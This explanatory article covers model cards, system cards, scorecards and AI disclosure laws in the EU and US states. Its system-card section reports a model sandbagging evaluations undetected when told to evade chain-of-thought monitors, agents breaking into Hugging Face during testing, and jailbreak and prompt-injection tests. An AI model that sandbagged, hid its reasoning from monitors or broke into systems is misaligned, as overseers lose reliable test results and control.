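# Transparency, risk communication and evaluation scorecards in the governance of large language models

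## What are these tools, and how are they meant to govern language models?

Transparency, risk communication and evaluation scorecards are ways of governing large language models through information. Someone publishes facts about a model or the company behind it, and readers are supposed to put pressure on the company. Under a conventional rule, by contrast, a government tells the company what it must or must not do.

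A large language model is a computer program that generates text and computer code. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. The developer, meaning the company or group that makes the model, feeds it an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts well what comes next. Further training then makes the model useful, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge from training.

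So they have to run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of items and a scoring rule, which allows people to compare models. It also matters whether the test covers only a model or the whole system, because a model is only part of what most people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software.

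### Documents, warnings and scorecards

Developers write several kinds of document about their own work. A model card describes one model's intended uses, training, test results and limits. A system card is usually longer and covers the model as the developer deploys it, including the safeguards around it, the risk tests and the reasons for release. In a safety framework, a developer sets a standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold.

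Risk communication means telling people about a danger in a form that helps them judge it and act on it. For chatbots, the natural audience is the user, who will probably never open a system card. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system. This is limited as risk communication because it doesn't tell users what could go wrong in the conversation.

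In a scorecard, outsiders grade several models or developers on the same set of criteria, called indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), for example, graded 14 developers on 100 indicators. Scorecards are attractive mainly because the graders choose the criteria, whereas a developer chooses what goes into its own model's card. But graders still depend heavily on what developers are willing to tell them. In the 2024 index, developers submitted the reports that the graders scored.

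### Why governments turn to disclosure

Only developers know which data went into training their models, what safety problems came up and how the models performed on internal tests. Outsiders cannot get this information by repeating the work. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public. Some of the secrecy has legitimate reasons, such as security and the protection of trade secrets, but it can also hide bad practice, including training on copyrighted work without permission.

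Economists call such an imbalance an information asymmetry, and it is the classic reason for requiring companies to disclose information. Journalists, consumer groups and competitors can uncover some of the missing information. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), a study of American disclosure laws, argues that their efforts never close the gap, because only a government can compel disclosure and require everyone to use the same measures, format and timing.

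Early model cards show why a common format is needed. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, examined several of them. Meta's card for LLaMA broke down the training data by source, to the half percentage point, but the card for its successor, LLaMA 2, mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA observed that differences this large make it hard for readers to compare models, or to tell whether a developer left something out to hide it or because it did not know.

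Governments also have reason to use disclosure because language models change faster than laws. The best models improve markedly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, and a detailed rule can be out of date before it applies. For instance, some current rules use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need stricter risk management. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a training threshold does not take into account. A requirement to report what developers tested and what they found should stay useful for longer, but Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) warn in *Targeting Transparency* that disclosure systems also decay unless their designers build in ways to update them.

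California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) to publish a "transparency report" with each new model. In the bill's findings, the legislature justified this by citing the rapidly moving frontier and voluntary reporting that was inconsistent and insufficient.

Disclosure is not the right tool for every danger. Weil and colleagues advise governments to use other tools when no agreed measures exist, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to run the scheme. Sometimes a ban is better. A label disclosing mercury in food, for example, would leave shoppers to protect themselves. The first condition applies to language models, since Bengio and colleagues describe research on how to measure AI capabilities and impacts as immature and fragmented.

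Another difficulty is that the people at risk cannot always protect themselves. A seat belt mainly protects the driver who wears it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, points out that individuals cannot similarly opt out of the effects of widely deployed AI on a whole society. If a model helps a stranger build a weapon, choosing a different chatbot does not protect the victims. Disclosure can help them only through somebody else, such as a regulator. The report calls transparency an instrumental goal, a foundation for accountability that often needs independent verification as well, and sums up this approach as "trust but verify".

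### The action cycle

The best-known account of how publishing information might change a company is the action cycle, which the American scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil developed in a series of papers and in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. The cycle has six parts. A disclosure requirement produces new information. A reader takes in the information and works out what it means for some choice, then chooses differently. The company notices the changed choices, works out the reasons for them, and responds.

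Their standard example is restaurant hygiene grades. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post in the window a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Inspectors use a 100-point checklist and deduct points for problems such as rodent droppings and poor hand-washing. In *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of the book, Fung, Graham and Weil (2009) report that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene across the county improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. This evidence comes from early research, chiefly a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the mechanism is clear enough. The grade concerns something diners already care about, they can read it at a glance, and they see it at the door when they are deciding where to eat. Fung and colleagues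 call such information "embedded" in the reader's routine, and they regard embedding in both the reader's and the company's routines as the most important condition for success.

In American hospitals, by contrast, Fung and colleagues judged that mandatory disclosure of errors had achieved little by 2004. The US Institute of Medicine had reported in 1999 that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. It recommended that hospitals disclose serious errors, and several states required it. But telling an error from an unlucky outcome took expert judgement, and key records were scattered across courthouses. Most patients ignored the report cards that did exist and continued to ask their doctor and their family, and many had no real choice of hospital because of where they lived or what their insurance covered.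 Errors also tended to happen with few people watching, so hardly anyone could catch a hospital that failed to report them.

A disclosure rule can fail at any one of these steps. Rules that made American employers label hazardous chemicals had little impact, partly because even well-informed workers had few other jobs to go to. With food labels, people do act on the information, but not always for the purpose Congress intended. Congress wanted to reduce heart disease and cancer, while many shoppers wanted to lose weight and could use the label to pick biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat. Companies can also respond in unintended ways. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the American requirement to declare sesame as an allergen. After it was introduced, more foods listed sesame as an ingredient, because over-reporting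 carried less risk of a penalty.

Modest weaknesses also compound. If each of the four links holds 80% of the time when the one before it has held, the whole chain holds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Companies sometimes act before anyone reads what they disclose. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, because they could guess how the figures would look. A developer might likewise fix a problem to avoid having to report it. But this works only while the developer expects people to read the report and care about what it says, so readers' reactions still matter even when the developer acts first.

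Shen and colleagues apply this reasoning to disclosures about AI training data and doubt that they would help consumers much. Full details would overwhelm an ordinary consumer. Even consumers who understood them might have no alternative, since most developers begin by training on as much of the internet as they can get. Developers could also comply by using vague phrases such as "publicly available online content" without changing anything. Shen and colleagues recommend writing these disclosures for intermediaries (journalists, academics, nonprofits) who can turn them into something that other people can use.

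### Five readers and what each has to decide

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, an article in Tech Policy Press, that transparency should start with the reader. They borrow from financial reporting the idea of "material" information, meaning information whose omission or misstatement could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. What is material therefore depends on the user, so no single report will serve everyone. Benchmark results, they write, may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker.

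The first audience is the ordinary user, who might ask a chatbot about chest pain and must then decide whether to rely on the answer or call a doctor. A table of test scores is little help. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Like the diner in Los Angeles, this user needs brief information when making the decision.

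A business customer, such as a firm that wants to sell a legal research tool, decides which model to build on and which safeguards to add, so it needs to know how each model tends to fail and what the developer has already done about it. The market version of the cycle probably works best for these customers, because they have the resources to study a long document, spend enough for a developer to notice when they leave, and can ask why a test is missing before they sign a contract.

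Researchers can use what developers disclose to decide what to examine next. If a developer reveals that it filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, a researcher can test whether the model lacks that knowledge. Researchers have little buying power, and they influence developers mostly by publishing results that journalists, customers and officials pick up. Environmental groups played the same role when they used pollution data to rank factories and made the rankings searchable by postcode.

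A regulator may be deciding whether to open an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues add that governments also decide whether existing safety practice is good enough or needs a new rule, and whether to buy a given AI product for public use. When governments act on what is disclosed, the cycle can bypass the market. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) describes how American banks had to publish their mortgage lending by race, income and neighbourhood. When the early data suggested discrimination, Congress allowed regulators to weigh a bank's lending record in deciding whether to approve its mergers, which was harder for a bank to ignore than an annoyed customer.

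Investors decide whether to buy a company's shares, and at what price. In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, Partnership on AI says investors are struggling to value the changes AI is bringing, and cites the stock market listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic as an example of the uncertainty. Investors want to know where the large risks lie and who on the board answers for them, which model cards do not usually cover. Their advantage is that companies watch the share price closely and feel a loss of investor confidence almost at once.

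Allison-Hope and Wallace have a stake in the draft guidance for companies that their article promotes, Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026). Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it. Much of their work also concerns investors, and their examples of what counts as material reflect this: corporate strategy, comparison with competitors and board-level responsibility. Their central point does not depend on them, though, because Fung, Graham and Weil reached it two decades earlier from food labels and hospital report cards, and NTIA reached it for AI in 2024.

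A developer that writes only for the readers and decisions it has foreseen will leave out details that an outsider would have recognized as important. Bommasani and colleagues argue for broad public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. A developer can partly reconcile broad disclosure with writing for particular readers. It can publish the same facts at several levels of detail, as one of the groups that advised NTIA proposed, and reserve the most sensitive for government. This takes more work, and someone must still decide what goes into the short version.

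Fung and colleagues' account of the action cycle also assumes, for the purposes of their argument, that the published information is accurate. This was not always true even for food. Shen and colleagues cite random checks from 1994 in which the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products had misstated vitamin A and C content. With language models, there are more reasons for doubt. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its new model failed nearly all of a set of test questions about biological weapons. Did the developer leave out other tests that went worse? Could an outsider run the same test and get the same result? Does failing those questions mean that the model could not help a real attacker? Did the developer carry out the test as described, and who would know if it had not? Would a user or a legislator understand what the result implies? If they did, would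 they do anything that the developer would notice?

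## What goes into a model card or a system card?

System cards grew out of model cards, which were much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that everyone who releases a trained model should publish a page or two with it, explaining what the model is for and how well it works for different people. Most of these researchers worked at Google, and their two examples covered models with narrow jobs, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected rude comments online.

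### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine sections and filled them in for a smile detector, which researchers at Google and the University of Toronto had trained on public photographs of celebrities. The card opens with *model details*, which include who made the model, when, which version it is and where to send complaints. Readers need the version to match a known bug to the right release. Under *intended use*, the developer lists the uses it had in mind and those it advises against. The smile detector's makers meant it for fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, and for describing pictures to blind people. They advised against using it to read emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only what each face looked like.

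*Factors* are things that might affect how well a model works, including groups of people, instruments (such as a cheap camera) and surroundings (such as bad light). The developer lists the factors that probably matter and the ones it tested, then explains any difference between the two lists. Skin type, camera and lighting probably matter to a smile detector, but its makers tested only age and gender because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the other three. This is one of the more useful parts of the template because it shows readers what has not been tested.

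Under *metrics*, the developer explains which errors it counts and why. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of a surveillance system, the operator worries about people the system misses, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms, so a single accuracy figure would serve neither. *Evaluation data* covers the test set, which should be available to outsiders and contain difficult cases as well as typical ones. A model built for a workplace of similar people, for example, should also be tested on children and the elderly. *Training data* should ideally get the same treatment. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some of it would be proprietary, and in that case asked for at least the basic proportions of different groups.

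The developer reports the results under *quantitative analyses*, broken down by the factors it tested. When the smile detector reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men overall. Under *ethical considerations*, the developer explains whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect someone's health or safety, who might be harmed, and what the developer did to prevent this. A developer that cannot work out a risk should write that the risk is unknown. *Caveats and recommendations* covers any remaining concerns, such as a group missing from the test data.

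A developer can still fill in the card misleadingly. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they also recommended outside audits.

### Why an average is not enough

Developers had repeatedly missed failures that affected particular groups until people in those groups complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Similarly, medical researchers had tested some drugs only on men, and women who took them received overdoses. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require separate trial results by age, race and gender.

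Mitchell and colleagues also want model cards to report results for combinations of groups, and they cite a 1976 lawsuit to explain why. Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman, accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, it could not be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

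Suppose a developer sells a customer-support model to online shops and tests it on 10,000 questions from shoppers. The model gets 400 wrong. That 4% error rate sounds good enough for most shops, but the rate is higher for some languages.

| Language | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 240 | 3% |
| Spanish | 1,500 | 60 | 4% |
| Vietnamese | 500 | 100 | 20% |
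| All | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

Vietnamese speakers get a wrong answer one time in five, but this barely affects the overall error rate because they asked only 5% of the questions. Even if the model got all their questions wrong, the overall rate would be just 8%.

The overall error rate can also fall while the rate for the worst-served group rises. If the next version makes errors on 2% of English questions and 30% of Vietnamese ones, with Spanish unchanged, the overall rate falls to 3.7%, and the developer can truthfully announce an improvement.

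The original results can also be split by topic. The model got 120 of the 2,000 questions about refunds wrong, or 6%. But 100 of those questions were in Vietnamese, and it got 60 of them wrong. A reader who saw only the results by language would find a 20% error rate, and one who saw only the results by topic would find 6%, but the rate for Vietnamese speakers asking about refunds is 60%. The type of error also matters, because the shop loses money when the model wrongly promises a refund, and the customer loses money when it wrongly refuses one.

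Results are less certain for small groups. With 100 questions, the true error rate for Vietnamese refunds probably lies between 50% and 70%. With ten questions, six of them wrong, it could be from about 30% to over 80%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore say it is especially important to publish confidence intervals (the range in which the true figure probably lies) with results for small groups. A shop can act on even a rough figure, for instance by sending Vietnamese refund requests to human staff.

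### What the related formats document

The breakdown does not explain why the model does so badly in Vietnamese. The training data is a likely cause, and several proposals from around 2018 concern data. Timnit Gebru, who also worked on model cards, and her colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet documents one dataset: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. In this case, a datasheet might show that only 1% of the training conversations were in Vietnamese.

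Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements specifically for language datasets. They were mainly concerned with whose language a dataset contains, so a data statement covers the dialect and background of the speakers and of the people who labelled the text. It might show that the Vietnamese examples in a dataset were translated from English, which a count of conversations would not.

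The dataset nutrition label, modelled on food labels, gives summary statistics to people deciding whether to use a dataset. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying how open a model release is, draws on the label's guidelines for its "data card", which covers a dataset's features, collection process and intended uses. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (Stoyanovich and Lewis, 2019) describes a New York University course in which students wrote nutritional labels for whole decision systems, not just datasets, and included how accurate each system was for different groups.

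IBM's FactSheets document an AI service, the product a customer buys, which may contain several models. A FactSheet covers the service's purpose, performance, safety and security. Of the early formats, it comes closest to what developers now call a system card.

In all of these formats, the author decides what the reader can see. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) presents a card that gives readers some of that control. They can type in their own sentences, upload their own data or define a new group, and see how the model performs. The online shop could paste in last month's Vietnamese questions, even if the developer had tested nothing similar. Crisan and colleagues developed the design with 30 experts and analysts, whose reactions are also evidence about whether readers understand such documents.

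### Why chatbots did not fit the template

Crisan and colleagues had trouble writing a model card even for a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. It was technically three models: a general one, a compressed copy, and a version of the copy with extra training for the task. They could not tell how much a card for the third should include about the first two.

Models like those behind ChatGPT are harder to evaluate, partly because people use them for so many things. The same model may explain a contract, write computer code and discuss someone's medication. Testing it in 20 languages, on 50 tasks and for five age groups would mean 5,000 combinations, or half a million questions at 100 per combination. Many of those questions would have no agreed right answer. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a drug, and whether the model should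 answer depends on who is asking.

Secrecy about training data, which Mitchell and colleagues treated as an exception, has become common. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the models' training data, size, architecture and training methods as undisclosed.

Developers also surround their models with safeguards and tools, which a document about the model alone would leave out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A model card in the 2018 sense would describe the two identically. Tools matter too, because a model that can send email or make payments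 can do damage that the same model in a plain chat window cannot.

A system card covers the whole system, which may contain several models. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), a newsletter article from The AI Research Center, gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI specified in the system card which of these models its main tests covered. Readers need to know this because a result for the reasoning model may not hold for a question that the router sends to the fast one.

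Developers also changed what they test. They can't cover every task, so they concentrate on the outcomes they most want to prevent, such as a model helping with a cyberattack. A system card may therefore describe in detail how a model responds to requests for help with hacking, but not how well it answers refund questions in Vietnamese. System cards have also done very little to solve the problem of documenting training data.

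The names "model card" and "system card" don't reliably indicate what a document contains. The change log of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction from "model card" to "system card", but another entry still refers to the previous model's "model card". The list on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page suggests a rough distinction, with system cards for chatbots and a model card for a classifier that only detects images of child sexual abuse.

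### OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. The card starts with a summary of the main safety findings. The section on data and training is only a few paragraphs long, and its only details about the data are that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. That is less than Mitchell and colleagues' minimum for proprietary data.

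Capability tests measure what the model could do in the wrong hands. The most important result is that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this finding meant that OpenAI needed safeguards under the framework even before its own staff could use the model.

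Misuse tests measure how easily someone can get harmful help from a model. OpenAI collects difficult conversations based on real use and measures how often the model's answers and actions stay within its policies. It runs these tests without the outer layers of protection to see how the model behaves on its own. It also picked cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in typical use. Separate tests cover users under 18, in six categories that include self-harm and eating disorders. These tests partly follow the 2018 idea that results should be reported separately for different groups.

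Jailbreaking means tricking a model into giving help it would normally refuse. OpenAI tests Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacking program whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. It also tests Astra against attackers that adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and the model passes that test only if it resists every attempt in a series. Even a model that resisted 99% of attempts, each independent of the others, would pass a series of 100 only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

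Astra can also act as an agent, reading web pages and email on a user's behalf, and an attacker can hide instructions there. OpenAI reports that resistance to such "prompt injection" rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in its own tests, which means failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. That failure rate might still be high enough for an attacker who can plant instructions on thousands of pages.

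Behaviour tests look for harmful actions that nobody asked for. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. The company checks the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra has more control over what appears there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI included this finding in the summary at the front.

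The safeguards are partly a response to a failure in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during an evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. For Astra, it encrypted the saved copies of the model and began to monitor all use of the model with tools, alerting staff who can stop the work. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before any internal use, and restricted that use at first. A similar monitoring system now covers customers' use of Astra with tools.

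OpenAI's case for release therefore depends heavily on its protections. OpenAI argues that Astra resists misuse better than its predecessor and that the surrounding safeguards are strong. It does not argue that Astra is too weak to cause serious harm, as a developer can when a model stays below a danger threshold. OpenAI itself judged whether the protections were strong enough.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that cards would let people compare models from different developers. OpenAI mainly compares Astra's safety test scores with those of its own earlier models, and it warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable because it keeps changing the tests, graders and policies. It has also retired some prompt-injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum. There are good reasons to replace an easy test, but these scores do little to help a business customer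 choose between OpenAI and a competitor.

The card also changes after publication. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable everywhere. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which had been wrong for the first three weeks because OpenAI ran the benchmark with the wrong settings. A week later it added an appendix on Dots, a line of always-on agents that use Astra.

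### How Anthropic's cards differ

Two days before OpenAI's release, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which covers one model in two "configurations" with different safeguards. The card is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the discussion forum LessWrong. Anthropic replaced both products in November with version 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews most of these documents, went through the new card in order. Its contents are broadly like those of OpenAI's card, with a summary of training and sections on tests for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, agents and alignment. Anthropic also assesses the model's welfare, in case the model has interests that deserve consideration. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training section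 from earlier cards.

The two companies handle risky users differently. Anthropic offers two products and decides who may have the less restricted one, while OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when its systems have flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Anthropic's restrictions are more visible to outsiders because the company publishes which organisations can apply.

Anthropic's release decision for Mythos 5.2 on biology also differed in form from OpenAI's decision on cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biological threshold, CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems, one of them involving bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in that scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that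 reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

These results are much more informative than a single score because they show that the model saves experts a great deal of time but does not yet produce workable plans. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 but complained that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed it. This is a serious weakness in a document meant to explain a release decision, because a developer that has not set a threshold in advance can always decide that the latest result falls below it.

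Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed another threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, but Mowshowitz did not accept this conclusion. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

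## What does the law make developers disclose?

Developers no longer publish documents like these entirely by choice. The European Union has required them to document general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. All four laws let developers choose most of their own tests and danger thresholds, so the laws do little about Mowshowitz's complaint that readers cannot tell where Anthropic sets its threshold. But they require developers to write certain things down by a deadline, and they set penalties.

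### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts models largely by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Stricter duties apply above 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

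Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, a developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Act exempts free, open-source models from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

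The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its Model Documentation Form lists who is entitled to each item of information. For instance, the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on a model are entitled to know what types of input and output it handles, but only the authorities are entitled to know how much computation and energy its training used. The form covers much more than most model cards do. The public has no right to see it, though the Code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of it.

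The training-data summary is public. Under the Commission's template, the developer names the large public datasets it used and lists the top 10% of internet domains it scraped, by amount of content taken. It gives the overall size of the data only in broad bands. This is still far more detail than in the GPT-6 Astra card, which describes the training data as "diverse datasets".

The Code's safety chapter also requires developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework and a report on each model. The report explains the risk tests, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers normally send it to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. They have to publish summaries of the two documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They must also report serious incidents. The deadline is two days if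 a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

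The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

### California

SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above this threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

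A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, tests for them, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and handles risks from models it uses internally. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to follow the framework is probably the most important part of the law, because it lets the state penalise a company for breaking its own promises. A company could respond by promising less, since SB 53 sets no minimum standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), described it as a "very light-touch approach" that simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

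Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller companies need only give their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

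The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A developer can therefore comply without reporting how often its model gives wrong answers in any of the languages it lists. The law also does not cover unsafe medical advice, which is a concern for ordinary users.

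Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

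SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller fraction for the leading developers. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to publish its short report faces no fine under it.

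The bill was stronger earlier in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also made the internal-use assessments confidential and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a sentence from California's findings that says "collective safety" depends partly on developers taking due care. New York's governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the governor considered the original too broad and not specific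 enough, and that the amendments brought it close to California's law.

Several differences from California's law remain. Developers in New York must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and large developers must register with the state. New York also exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Perhaps the most useful difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. If developers' frameworks turn out to be vague, the department may be able to ask for more without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million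 for later ones.

In early July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that includes the audit requirement California had dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the law as the first in any state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the safety framework do not become compulsory until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The firm regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard because developers are unlikely to build separate versions of a frontier model for each state.

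| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much as in California, for models with a link to the state | Large frontier developers |
| What they write | Technical documentation, training-data summary; above 10²⁵, also a safety framework and risk report | Safety framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries | Safety framework, transparency report, registration | Safety framework, internal-use summaries, annual audit |
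| Who receives it | Mostly the AI Office; business customers get part of it | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; Department of Financial Services | The public; emergency management agency |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
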